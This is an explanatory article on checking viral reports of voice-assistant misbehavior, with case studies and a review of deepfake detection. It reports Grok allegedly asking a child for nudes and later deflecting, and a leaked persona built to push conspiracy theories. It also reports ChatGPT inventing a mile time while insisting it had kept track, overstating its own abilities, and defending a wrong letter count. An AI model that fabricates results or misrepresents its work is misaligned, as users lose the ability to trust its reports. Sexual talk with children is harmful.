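# Verifying viral reports of AI misbehavior from voice assistants

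## What is being claimed when a voice assistant is reported to misbehave?

A voice product is a deployed assistant that people talk to and that answers aloud, through a phone, smart speaker, car or toy. Current ones run on large language models, programs that build an answer piece by piece by predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, through voice conversation or dictation. Users occasionally post that an assistant said something threatening or uncanny. Often such a post is a single-conversation report, meaning a claim about what an AI product said or did that rests on one exchange with one user.

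In an invented example, Dana has a voice conversation open on her phone while she puts her daughter to bed. She says goodnight, and the assistant replies, "Goodnight. I'll be watching her while you sleep." Dana starts filming and asks the assistant to repeat itself, but it apologizes and denies having said it. She posts the twenty-second clip and a screenshot of the transcript with the caption "My phone threatened my daughter." Within a day, about forty people say goodnight to the same assistant, and all of them get a polite reply.

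### From the spoken words to the spoken answer

A turn starts when something gives the product access to the microphone. Amazon says that users of its assistant Alexa+ say "Alexa" once and can then talk back and forth without repeating it. In ChatGPT, the user taps a voice icon, and the conversation can continue in the background while the phone is locked. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns that the newest mode may respond when people are talking to one another. So Dana's goodnight could have triggered an answer even though she never meant to address the phone.

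How the sound is processed next depends on the architecture. In a cascade, one model turns the speech into text, a language model answers in text, and a third model reads the answer aloud. The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature worked like this. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) points out that the language model in a cascade receives the words but not the tone or pacing. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, so any transcript is a by-product. Older speech-to-speech products wait for a silence before they answer. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it takes in sound and produces speech at the same time. It can start speaking, wait, interrupt or call a tool many times a second.

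ChatGPT's settings offer all of these designs under the name Voice. Standard works turn by turn and transcribes speech first, Advanced is the older speech-to-speech version, and Live is full-duplex. Free users of Live get a different model from Plus subscribers. Some of Dana's forty imitators were probably talking to a different model from hers.

Before the model answers, the product assembles its context, which is everything the model receives: hidden instructions, persona, memory, earlier turns and tool results. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, a guide for developers who build their own products on GPT-Live, the hidden instructions can run to 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer can load up to 128 earlier messages before the call begins, and during the call the developer's software can add instructions or facts that the user never sees. When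 a long call has filled more than 90% of the available space, the system switches to a replacement copy of the model. The replacement receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, part of it in summary, so the user may remember exact words from earlier in the call that the model no longer has.

A persona is a selectable character or style that changes the instructions the model receives. Alexa+ has four, Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, which Amazon says change the tone but not the capabilities. GeekWire gives the example of asking Alexa how it is going. Brief might answer "All systems operational" and Sweet something like "radiating pure joy!", with different wording each time. Personas can change much more than tone. In August 2025, the website of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed its hidden persona instructions. The OECD's incident monitor classed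 the exposure as an AI incident in *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025). 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* showed that one persona had instructions to convince users that conspiracy theories are true. Someone who reports a paranoid rant from that persona may be describing a product that followed its makers' instructions.

Memory is information from a user's earlier conversations that the product adds to later ones. Suppose Dana's family played a ghost-story game with the assistant a week before, and the product saved a note that they enjoy spooky talk at bedtime. Only Dana's context would contain that note.

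For web search or harder reasoning, the voice model, GPT-Live, hands the task to a stronger text model. At launch this was GPT-5.5; for developers, OpenAI now names GPT-6 Astra or a model from another company. OpenAI's *Voice agents* advises developers to give the two models separate prompts, one for speaking behavior and the other for business rules. The voice model may paraphrase what the text model returns, so an alarming sentence can come from a harmless tool result, such as a notice from a connected baby camera that monitoring is on.

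A safety filter checks the exchange as it happens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), when the system detects possibly unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text, or end the conversation. Some of these steps happen while the model is already speaking, so a user may hear the filter cut off a sentence halfway through. In a cascade, by contrast, the developer can hold the text back until it has passed a check, then turn it into speech. The network can also change how the voice sounds. When packets of sound arrive late, the transport software stretches the audio to cover the gap and then briefly speeds it up, which could account for a few of the "its voice changed" stories.

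The transcript comes last, and it is where the architectures differ most. In a cascade, the transcript of the user's words is the same text that the language model worked from. With a speech-to-speech model, a separate recognition model transcribes the user's side, and OpenAI's developer reference *Realtime* advises treating the result as "a rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript has the user reporting an "otoo accident" while the spoken reply correctly refers to an auto accident. Full-duplex speech adds another difficulty, because two people talking over each other do not produce separate turns. Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI's server infers whose turn it is to speak and divides the stream into messages. The newest message stays provisional, and its text, timing and even speaker can change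 as more sound comes in. The app displays this provisional version, while the analytics records get the final one. If Dana took her screenshot during the call, it could differ from the company's record without anyone having altered either.

### Why a rare answer can appear once and not again

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The product then samples from these probabilities, meaning it picks one token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. The table gives invented probabilities for the word that follows "Goodnight. I'll be", first for an account with no history and then for one whose memory contains the note about ghost stories.

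| Next word | Account with no history | Account with the ghost-story note |
|---|---|---|
| here | 0.900 | 0.55 |
| quiet | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| around | 0.029 | 0.07 |
| watching | 0.001 | 0.30 |

On the account with no history, the assistant says "watching" about once in a thousand goodnights. Dana could have heard it on that one occasion, and forty strangers could easily miss it. Each word becomes part of the context for the next, so one unlikely word can change the rest of the answer. After "watching", "her while you sleep" is a fairly ordinary way to finish the sentence. On the account with the note, the same sentence would turn up every few evenings, but the forty strangers would still get it only about once in a thousand goodnights because their accounts don't have the note.

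Companies can adjust how tokens are drawn. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains a setting called top-P, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the total is 0.5, the third can never appear. With a total of 0.95, "watching" would be impossible on the account with no history, because the probabilities of "here" and "quiet" already add up to more than that. It would remain quite possible on the other account. Users do not normally know which settings a voice product uses.

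Another setting, temperature, controls how random the choice is, and at zero the product always takes the most likely token. This makes answers mostly, but not entirely, repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reported giving an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server's load varied. A server processes many users' requests together, the size of the group affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all thousand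 texts were identical. The test used a text model and a short prompt, so the figures do not carry over to a voice product. The mechanism probably does, so even the voice product's maker, with the original input, may need special software to reproduce the original output.

### What the user, the investigator and the company can see

Dana knows what people said in the room and what came out of the speaker, as far as her hearing and memory allow. She can read the transcript and look up which mode she was using. She can't see the hidden instructions, the text that a background model passed to the voice model, or the probabilities.

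An outside investigator has the clip, the screenshot, Dana's account of the evening, and a subscription whose context differs from hers. Access through the developer interface helps less than it seems to, because investigators who use it write the hidden instructions themselves and test the model without the rest of the product.

The company can in principle see nearly everything in the path if it kept a log, which is a stored record of the conversation and the system's state during it. Companies differ in how long they keep recordings and who may look at them. Even a detailed log has gaps. The server produces speech faster than the phone plays it, so when a user interrupts, some of the generated audio is never played. OpenAI gives developers a command to trim the unheard part, but using it also deletes the server's transcript of that answer. The records may also be split between two companies.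 For example, a toy maker that builds on GPT-Live can run the background model itself, using another supplier if it likes. OpenAI then handles the speech while the toy maker handles the reasoning and tool results, so neither company can see the whole path.

### Four claims in one caption

"My phone threatened my daughter" reads as one assertion. It contains at least four, and they need different evidence:

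- Occurrence: the exchange happened as the user describes it.
- Unprompted production: the product gave the answer without anyone having set it up to.
- Cause: a particular mechanism explains the answer.
- Frequency: it happens often enough to matter.

Dana's clip is weaker evidence that the assistant said the sentence than its viewers suppose, because she began filming afterward. It shows an apology, and language models readily apologize for things they never said. The screenshot is better evidence, though it has the weaknesses of any speech-to-speech transcript. If the company finds the audio and it contains the sentence word for word, that would settle whether the assistant said it.

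It is still unclear whether the assistant produced the words unprompted. Dana's teenage son might have picked up the phone at seven o'clock, asked the assistant to play a ghost and told it to stay in character until morning. A genuine recording of the bedtime minute would not show this. To rule it out, someone has to read the conversation from the start, along with the persona and the memory that went into it. It also matters who set up the ghost act. If the son asked for a ghost, the product followed a request. But if a stored note led it to carry a week-old game into a child's bedtime without anyone asking, Dana has a fair complaint about the product's design.

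Suppose the log rules out the son as the cause and contains both the ghost-story note and the notice from the baby camera. Either could have produced "I'll be watching her", the note as a leftover joke or the notice as a clumsy report of a true fact. The assistant could also have sampled an unlikely response that neither influenced. The log alone can't settle which explanation is right, so the company would have to rerun the conversation with one of the two items removed. None of this supports the cause Dana's caption implies, that the assistant has sinister intentions toward her child. Asking the assistant why it said this does not help much, because its explanation is another sampled answer.

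Estimating how often a misbehavior occurs requires the total number of uses or conversations, which a single case cannot supply, however well documented. The forty polite replies are weak evidence about frequency, and only for accounts without Dana's history. They are almost no evidence about whether her exchange took place. Companies' published safety scores do not show how often misbehavior occurs either. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on a test of emotional reliance, against 0.88 for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. But OpenAI built the test from hard cases on which the older models did badly, and it warns in the system card that the results do not reflect rates in real use.

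The four claims do not have to be established in order. A company could count sentences like Dana's in its logs without understanding the cause. Even if Dana invented the whole evening, the memory feature could still be doing this to other families. How frequent the behavior must be to matter depends on the harm and the number of users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly voice and dictation users got such an answer, about 150 people would get one each week, and hardly any outsider who tried to reproduce it would succeed.

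## What settled the best-documented cases?

Dana's story is invented, but owners of real products have made very similar complaints. Four recent ones are documented well enough to consider separately whether the incident happened, whether the assistant produced the output unprompted, what caused it, and how often it happens. Nobody has established any of this in one case, while in another the head of the company settled nearly all of it in a couple of sentences.

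### A remark to a boy in a Tesla

In October 2025 Farah Nasser, a Canadian journalist, was driving her Tesla with her 12-year-old son, her 10-year-old daughter and her daughter's friend, also 10. A software update had added Grok to some Teslas in Canada that month. According to AutoGuide's *Tesla's Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*, the boy first asked Grok about the sugar in his sister's dessert and got an ordinary answer. He then switched to a persona named Gork, which the menu described as a "lazy male", and started a debate about whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better soccer player. During the debate, Nasser says, Grok asked him, "Why don't you send me some nudes?"

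Nobody recorded the original exchange. After pulling into her garage, Nasser sent the children indoors and filmed herself talking to Grok to see whether it would happen again. The TikTok video shows this later conversation, and it had 3.4 million views when Daily Hive described it. Nasser asks Grok whether it remembers the soccer debate, and it calls her a weirdo and then blames its "evil twin". She tells it that it asked her earlier to send it something, and asks what that was. "A nude, probably," Grok replies. When she asks why, it makes a crude joke about being aroused. When she objects that it was talking to a 10-year-old, it denies that it was the one speaking, and later suggests it may have meant "newt".

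The video is better evidence than Dana's clip of an apology because, in the exchange as Daily Hive reports it, Grok introduced the word "nude" without Nasser saying it first. Grok may have drawn on the earlier conversation, if that was still in its context. But a persona written for crude jokes might well finish the sentence that way for anybody. An investigator could have tried to separate these explanations by putting the same question to Gork on an account that had never discussed soccer. If Gork answered "a nude" there too, the video would be almost no evidence about the earlier exchange. It would still show that Grok talked about sex in that car with very little encouragement, which makes the unrecorded remark easier to believe. Nasser also tells Grok that it spoke to a 10-year-old, while the press reports have it speaking to her 12-year-old. With three children in the car, this may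 be a slip of the tongue, but a recording of the earlier conversation would have cleared it up.

The settings make it harder to tell whether anyone prompted the remark. In MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk's Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes*, Nasser says that the setting for explicit content was off, but that she had not turned on kids mode. Her son chose the persona. She told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that "lazy male" was a poor description of it, and that a label such as "R-rated" would have kept him from pressing the button. If the remark happened, the persona's hidden instructions are the most obvious possible cause, since the instructions that leaked from Grok's website two months earlier did far more than set a tone. But this is a guess without the instructions Gork was using in that car.

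CBC could not verify the conversation. When it asked xAI for comment, it got what looked like an automated message, "Legacy media lies." Daily Hive received the same three words, and Tesla did not answer CBC. Tesla may have had no record to check. IBTimes UK's *Outraged Mum Blasts Elon Musk's AI 'Grok'* summarizes Tesla's support page as stating that xAI processes Grok conversations and that Tesla does not store them under a vehicle's identity. xAI is therefore the only company likely to have held a log, and it gave no sign of having looked. The OECD's *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, nevertheless treats the episode as having led to harm. I think Grok probably made the remark, but none of the four claims is settled.

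### A question about a four-year-old's clothes

The next report started from evidence not much stronger, but it ended very differently. In early 2026 Christine Hosterman, a mother in Texas, plugged in her Alexa device to ask about cooking a sweet potato, according to her Facebook post, quoted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Asked four-year-old girl what she was wearing*. Her four-year-old daughter, Stella, asked for a silly story and then began telling her own, about a princess. WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Partway through the story, Alexa interrupted and said, "Hold that thought, I'd love to see what you're wearing." Stella said she had a skirt on, and Alexa answered, "Let me take a look at your skirt."

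When Hosterman confronted the device, it apologized, said it could not see anything, and called its response "confusing and inappropriate". She switched it off and complained to Amazon. She says the text of the conversation had changed when she switched it back on.

WXIX, a Cincinnati television station, asked Dave Hatter, a technology expert who had written software for 25 years, about the screenshots. Hatter thought an AI was unlikely to go so far off script on its own. It felt to him more like a human, a potential predator who had noticed a child and was steering the conversation. His reasoning depends on the product having no ordinary reason to ask to see someone's clothes.

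Amazon said the sentence did have an ordinary use. Alexa+ has a feature, Show and Tell, that uses the device's camera to describe what is in view, so a customer can ask, for example, what product she is holding. According to Amazon, Alexa misunderstood something as a request for this feature and tried to start it, but a safeguard blocked it because a child profile was in use, and the camera never turned on. Amazon added that it was "functionally impossible" for its employees to enter a conversation and speak as Alexa.

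As worded, that denial covers only employees, and Hatter's predator could equally have been an outsider. Hosterman's own screenshots give a better reason to prefer Amazon's account. IBTimes UK's *Texas Mom Ditches All Her Alexa Devices* quotes a further line from them. After asking to see the skirt, Alexa added, "This experience isn't quite ready for kids yet, but I am working on it!" A camera feature that starts and is then blocked on child profiles would produce roughly this sequence, whereas an intruder with an interest in the child would have no reason to say that line. The article's headline, however, has Alexa asking about the girl's pants and doesn't connect the question to a blocked feature.

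Amazon did not dispute the exchange, which settles that it happened largely as reported. It also accepted that nobody had intentionally asked for the feature. The explanation of the cause is well supported but incomplete, because Amazon has not said which of Stella's words Alexa interpreted as a request. She might have mentioned a dress in a story about a princess, but that is speculation. Amazon gave no figure for how often the feature had misfired with other children.

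The changed transcript is harder to judge. Amazon says that employees cannot edit what Alexa said, and that the on-screen text appears progressively and "may update automatically as the conversation is finalized". OpenAI's app handles provisional messages similarly, so an innocent change is entirely possible. Amazon's explanation would be more convincing if someone had compared both versions with the audio, which Amazon says customers can play back.

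Hosterman was not satisfied, and part of her objection holds even if Amazon's whole account is correct. Alexa detected that the user was a child and still asked to see her skirt. Amazon seems to have accepted some of this objection, because it changed Alexa to reply only that the feature is not available when a child profile is in use.

### Noises in the middle of a count

Screenshots would have been nearly useless in the next case, in June 2026. A Reddit user had Alexa+ count to 40 in Spanish to help two five-year-olds fall asleep, and posted video in which breathing and "guttural sounds" interrupt the counting. The user claimed the sounds had occurred at least ten times. TechRadar's *Is your Amazon Echo haunted?* reports that they also came from a second Echo in another room. That makes a damaged speaker an unlikely explanation. When the user pressed Alexa about the noises, it attributed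 them to something in its "environment".

Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* gave fair reasons for doubt. The video consisted of several clips joined together, none of the site's staff could reproduce the noises on their own devices, and only one other person in the comments described something similar. TechRadar considered user error and AI fakery, but thought a fault in Alexa+ far more likely and guessed that its new expressive voice had gone too far. According to Povéda (2026), in *Alexa : Amazon corrige le bug des respirations effrayantes*, some people online accused the family of staging the incident for attention.

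The family was right. On July 2, Android Authority's *Alexa no longer sounds possessed, as Amazon fixes bizarre noises* (2026) reported Amazon's explanation that the fault was in the text-to-speech engine, the part of a cascade that reads the finished answer aloud. The engine handled answers of normal length but could fail on long runs of sequential content, such as a list of numbers. By then the site was describing a broader failure, in which Alexa also skipped numbers, repeated them and lost its place. Amazon had started to release a fix.

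If the fault really was in the last stage, the language model may have written a perfect list from one to forty. A transcript made from that text would have shown nothing wrong, and only a sound recording could have documented the problem. As Povéda noticed, Amazon's explanation covers why the engine failed but not why the failure sounded like heavy breathing. Once the fix has reached every device, nobody outside Amazon can ask an Echo to count to 40 to test whether length was really the trigger, or whether Spanish had anything to do with it.

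A related fault appeared within months. In October, McNeal's (2026) *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out* collected reports from the previous month that Alexa had got stuck repeating the syllable "la" for several minutes. Some users blamed a recent update. A day after McNeal's article, PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát* reported that Amazon had confirmed a fault, begun repairing it, and said it affected a small share of Alexa+ users. That description, which includes no number, is about as close as Amazon came to giving a frequency in any of these cases.

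In December 2026, a very similar request went wrong on a different company's product. Emma, a video avatar with the face and voice of a real actress, was released on November 9 by the Seattle company Nuance Labs. *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter*, by Ameesha S, describes a clip in which a woman asks Emma to say the letter "A" 100 times without stopping. Emma seems reluctant at first, then complies. After a while the letter turns into unintelligible words, the voice becomes stranger, and the sequence ends in something like a demonic laugh.

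Amazon's explanation may not apply to Emma, although both products failed during long, monotonous speech. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) describes a single full-duplex model that handles sound and picture together, so there may be no separate speech engine that could have failed. A looser connection is still plausible, because several dozen identical vowels are an odd sequence for any model to continue. Only Nuance Labs could say with any confidence whether that happened here, and the coverage of the clip includes no explanation from the company. In *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, Skinner asked the company for comment on the wider phenomenon.

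Emma's case is only a few days old, and outsiders could make good progress on it without the company because the avatar is open to the public. Someone could make the same request fifty times, record every attempt, and publish how many of the fifty ended in laughter.

### The runner and the letter e

A content creator who goes by Husk films ChatGPT's voice mode failing at easy tasks. In one video, he asks it to time him while he runs a mile, and it makes up a time and insists that it kept track. Laurie Segall played the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on *Mostly Human* in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year*, Altman called the problem "a known issue", said that the voice model couldn't start a timer or keep time, and said that it might take "another year before something like that works well".

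Husk then played Altman's answer to ChatGPT, which replied that some voice models might not have the ability, "but I do". He asked it to time another mile and told it almost at once that he had finished. ChatGPT gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds. An assistant's description of its own abilities is poor evidence about them.

Altman's statement settled more than any other company's answer in these cases because of the kind of cause he named. If the product has no clock, it cannot measure a run, so every running time it reports is invented, even one that happens to be close. The model may sometimes decline to time a run, but nobody needs to count failures to know how often the times it does give are invented. It also doesn't matter whether Husk had prepared the conversation in some way before he started filming.

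His letter-counting videos are messier. In July, a day after OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, Husk asked it how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". It answered two, but the correct answer is four. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* mentions another user who asked the model about the Rs in "strawberry" and also got a wrong answer. On September 13 Husk posted a new attempt with "seventeen", and this time the answer was three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the assistant spelled the word out correctly but still did not change its answer.

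In the same clip, ChatGPT claimed that its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee corrected this in a public reply to Husk, explaining that the voice was GPT-Live-1 and that it had not passed the question to a stronger model in this conversation. When Husk asked why a user's repeated objections would not make it do so, the employee called that a "good point".

The employee's reply was useful because viewers could not have worked out from the clip which model had answered. But Landymore does not say whether the employee checked a record of Husk's call or simply knew how the product usually behaves. Naming the model also does not explain why it miscounts, or why it keeps giving a wrong total after spelling out the evidence against it.

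Husk could have told ChatGPT beforehand to insist on three, and the clip can't rule this out. But viewers don't have to rely on his honesty, because the question takes five seconds to ask and other people have got comparable mistakes from the same model. His clips don't show how often it fails, though. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) describes a man who asks ChatGPT for something simple every day and posts the footage of it failing. Any correct answers have much less chance of an audience. Axios accepts that the failures are real but complains that his viewers draw "the broadest possible conclusion from the narrowest possible failure". That seems right about the letter counting, but the broad conclusion that the timer never works was correct.

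### An explanation that may not fit every report

In February and March 2018, before Alexa ran on a large language model, Echo owners reported that their speakers had laughed for no reason. WAMC (2018) quotes a Reddit user who was trying to turn off lights that kept coming back on. After the third request, Alexa stopped responding and "did an evil laugh". Amazon confirmed the laughter and said that Alexa had, in rare circumstances, mistakenly heard "Alexa, laugh". It disabled that command, replaced it with the longer "Alexa, can you laugh?", and had Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing.

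This explanation fits the person with the lights, who was giving spoken commands when the laugh came. It fits some other reports less well. Fortune (2018) quotes a user whose Echo Dot, in a bathroom, had twice played a woman's laugh at about ten in the evening. The app gave no indication that the device had heard a command, and the laugh was not Alexa's normal one. A misheard command should leave some trace in the app, though the app may have failed to show it. The user had at first suspected that the television was sending its sound to the speaker, and something like that may have happened. Amazon's statement gives a plausible cause for the wave of laughter as a whole, but it does not establish what happened in that bathroom.

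### Evidence and outcomes

| Case | What outsiders had | Company's answer | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in a Tesla, 2025 | People in the car; video of a later exchange | Automated message from xAI; nothing from Tesla | Nothing | All four claims |
| Alexa+ and the skirt, 2026 | Screenshots | Misfired camera feature; product changed | Occurrence; nobody meant to start the feature; probable cause | What Alexa misheard; frequency |
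| Alexa+ counting noises, 2026 | Video; repeats on two devices | Fault in the speech engine; fix on its way | Occurrence; an ordinary request was enough; faulty component | Why the fault sounded like breathing; frequency |
| Alexa+ repeating "la", 2026 | Several users' reports; video | Fault confirmed; few users affected | Occurrence | Cause; what "few" means |
| Emma and the letter "A", 2026 | Video | No explanation in the coverage | Nothing yet | All four, though anyone can test it |
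| ChatGPT timing a mile, 2026 | Video; a second attempt | Known issue; the model has no timer | All four claims | Very little |
| ChatGPT counting letters, 2026 | Videos; another user's similar error | Named the model; no stronger model involved | Occurrence; an ordinary question is enough; which model answered | Why it miscounts; frequency |
| Alexa laughing, 2018 | Many owners' reports | Misheard command; command replaced | Occurrence; probable cause for many reports | Laughs with no command in the app |

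In every case where the cause is known even roughly, someone at the company gave an explanation. Journalists found the witnesses, collected the clips and asked the right people, but none identified a mechanism before the company did. TechRadar's guess about the expressive voice was fairly close, while Hatter, working from the same screenshots that later supported Amazon's account, was probably very far off.

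Being able to repeat the behavior also reduced the need to trust the person who reported it. A user could reproduce the counting noises, the invented running times and the miscounted letters with one short request. Nobody needed to reproduce the remark about Stella's skirt, because Amazon answered Hosterman's complaint and did not dispute what her screenshots showed. Nasser had neither advantage. She was arguably the most credible witness in the table, a professional journalist with three children in the car. Her credibility was not enough, because nobody knew how to repeat the request and the company would not investigate.

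Amazon's explanations deserve some suspicion, since no outsider has checked them against its records. Admitting a fault usually makes a company somewhat more credible, but less so in the Hosterman case, because a misfired camera feature was a far more comfortable explanation for Amazon than a stranger talking to a child. The extra line in Hosterman's screenshots is therefore especially important evidence.

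No case in the table turned out to be a hoax, but this is probably weak evidence of how common hoaxes are. A company that searches its logs for a reported exchange and finds nothing has no fault to announce and no fix to release, and it may prefer not to publicly accuse a frightened customer of lying. The public would then hear nothing more about the report, and to outsiders it would look much like Nasser's.

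## Is the recording or transcript genuine and complete?

Nobody has exposed any of the well-documented voice reports as a hoax, but people do fake the output of AI products. The clearest example involves text. On May 14, 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, which puts an AI-written summary at the top of its search results. Users soon posted screenshots of real answers that advised them to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Another screenshot appeared to show the feature telling a depressed person to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) treated this answer as real until a May 24 correction, which cited a Google spokeswoman as saying it was faked. Four days later, The New Daily (2024) was still listing the jump among the feature's answers. Quartz also listed it, in an article about the blog post in which Google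 denied that the feature had given that answer.

In that post, *AI Overviews*, Google complained of a very large number of faked screenshots, including some with dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. Journalists could not have spotted the fakes by their absurdity, because the real answers were just as absurd. Screenshots are also easy to fake, because an ordinary browser lets anyone change the words on a page before capturing it. The evidence against the bridge screenshot is mostly Google's word, but Google admitted the glue and rocks answers were real in the same post, which makes its denial more believable.

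Google also suggested that people who saw such a screenshot run the search themselves. But by then the company had made more than a dozen changes to the feature, so repeating the search might not reproduce a genuine result. Its spokeswoman had earlier mentioned examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", but failing to reproduce an example doesn't show that it was doctored.

### Staging, cutting and re-enacting

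The easiest way to record an assistant saying something sinister is to tell it what to say before filming. A prankster could tell the assistant, "For the rest of this chat, when I say goodnight, answer that you'll be watching her while I sleep," then start filming and say goodnight. The clip would have the product's real voice, and the transcript would contain the sentence. Audio forensics can't expose the trick because the recording is genuine.

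The setup may not appear in the settings. OpenAI says that its preset personalities do not apply to Live, but that users can ask for a different tone or style during a conversation. Some products also accept custom instructions, which the user writes once and the model receives in every chat. A memory saved during an earlier game could have the same effect. An investigator should therefore ask the poster for the whole conversation from its first turn, and for a screen recording that scrolls through the persona, custom instructions and saved memories. These can reveal a game that an honest poster forgot or didn't know someone else had played, but a dishonest poster can delete the memory before recording the screen.

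Cutting a recording can hide the same setup. In November 2024, TestingCatalog described a share button in ChatGPT's iPhone app that saved the last 20 seconds of a voice conversation as a video, which the user could then trim further. Even someone using the button in good faith would have left out the beginning of a longer conversation. A short clip is not a sign of dishonesty, but it can't show that the assistant spoke unprompted. A reader can check by asking for the original file and whatever came before it. If the poster has only the short version, the chat history may still contain the earlier turns.

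Cuts in the middle of a recording are harder to find. A listener can check whether background noise, such as a fan, a television or traffic, jumps at the suspicious moment. Software offers limited help. *PartialEdit* (2025) trained models to find words that an editing program had replaced, but did not attempt to find where words had been removed. *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (2026) points out that even a clear splice is ambiguous, because it can join two pieces of genuine speech. Cutting out a child's surname for privacy leaves much the same mark as cutting out a prankster's instructions to the assistant.

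Some clips show a re-enactment. The poster didn't record the original remark, so they get the assistant to repeat it and film that. This is fine if the poster says so, as Farah Nasser did about her conversation with Grok, but other accounts repost clips with new captions that leave out the explanation. An investigator should find the earliest upload, ask when filming began, and compare the creation time of the video file with the time of the conversation in the app. A determined faker can change a file's date, but most mix-ups of this kind probably don't involve deliberate fakery.

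### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector estimates whether speech is synthetic, so it is usually little help in checking an assistant's voice. A genuine recording of ChatGPT or Alexa is synthetic speech, and a perfect detector would flag it. The result would be informative mainly if it were "human", which might mean that a person was imitating the assistant. A detector could also help check the other voice in the clip, such as a child's who seems to be answering.

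People are not very good at telling real voices from fake ones, and they have become more suspicious of real ones. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Each clip had an even chance of being real or fake, and the fakes came from 138 systems. Players recognized 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a smaller 2021 study, but only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. The players were volunteers who had been asked to judge whether each clip was fake, so the figures may not carry over to people scrolling through TikTok. Still, even many comments saying that a voice "sounds AI" are poor evidence that a recording is fake.

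The study's own detector got 94.5% right on the clips in the game, but other detectors have done much worse on audio from social media. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, taken from seven platforms in 14 languages. It measured each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech. Random guessing would give 50%. On a standard laboratory test, seven of the eleven had error rates below 2%. On the social media clips, all eleven were between 40% and 50%, and the best detector in the laboratory went from 0.15% to 49.4%. Retraining that detector on more realistic speech lowered its error rate to about 28%, which is still far too high to settle a dispute.

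Commercial detectors do better. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio that users had flagged as suspicious during 2024, and the best of eight commercial products classified 89% of it correctly. This figure is probably slightly too high, because when the labelers could not trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

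Even if the 89% figure is accurate, the detector's flags are less reliable when most clips are real. Suppose 10 out of every 100 clips are fake, and the detector is right 89% of the time on both real and fake clips. It would flag about 9 of the fakes and about 10 of the 90 real clips, so a flagged clip would be slightly more likely to be real than fake.

A typical voice-assistant clip is also hard for detectors to classify, because one device has played the voice aloud and another has recorded it across a room. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detector company's paper, reports that detectors had equal error rates of 38% to 56% on EchoFake, a benchmark that includes speech re-recorded this way. Processing on the phone may increase the errors. In *AUDDT* (2025), a standard detector labeled 82% of software-enhanced real speech as fake. Chandra and colleagues found that background music reduced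 accuracy by about 18%, even for models they had retrained on similar clips.

When someone has replaced only a few words in a recording, the genuine remainder can mislead a detector that judges the clip as a whole, according to the review *Partially Edited Audio* (2026). Models that try to locate the changed words could help, but *SPADE* (2026) reports that these models almost always did poorly on editing systems absent from their training data, and that added noise made them significantly worse.

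For a clip of an assistant, knowing which system produced the voice would be more useful. Identifying the system, called attribution, works very well when the possible sources are known. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports 99.76% accuracy at picking the right speech generator from those used in training. For unfamiliar generators, the method in *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) compares a clip with written descriptions of candidate systems and ranks them. It scored 58.4% on a scale where always ranking the right system first earns 100% and always ranking it second earns 50%. Attribution could expose somebody who had copied Alexa's voice with another company's software, but not the prankster who gave his instructions before filming, because the voice in his clip really is the assistant's.

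### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that the maker of an AI system hides in the system's output so that software can recognize that output later. Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, to supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and its developer interface. Google DeepMind says all audio from its own models carries SynthID.

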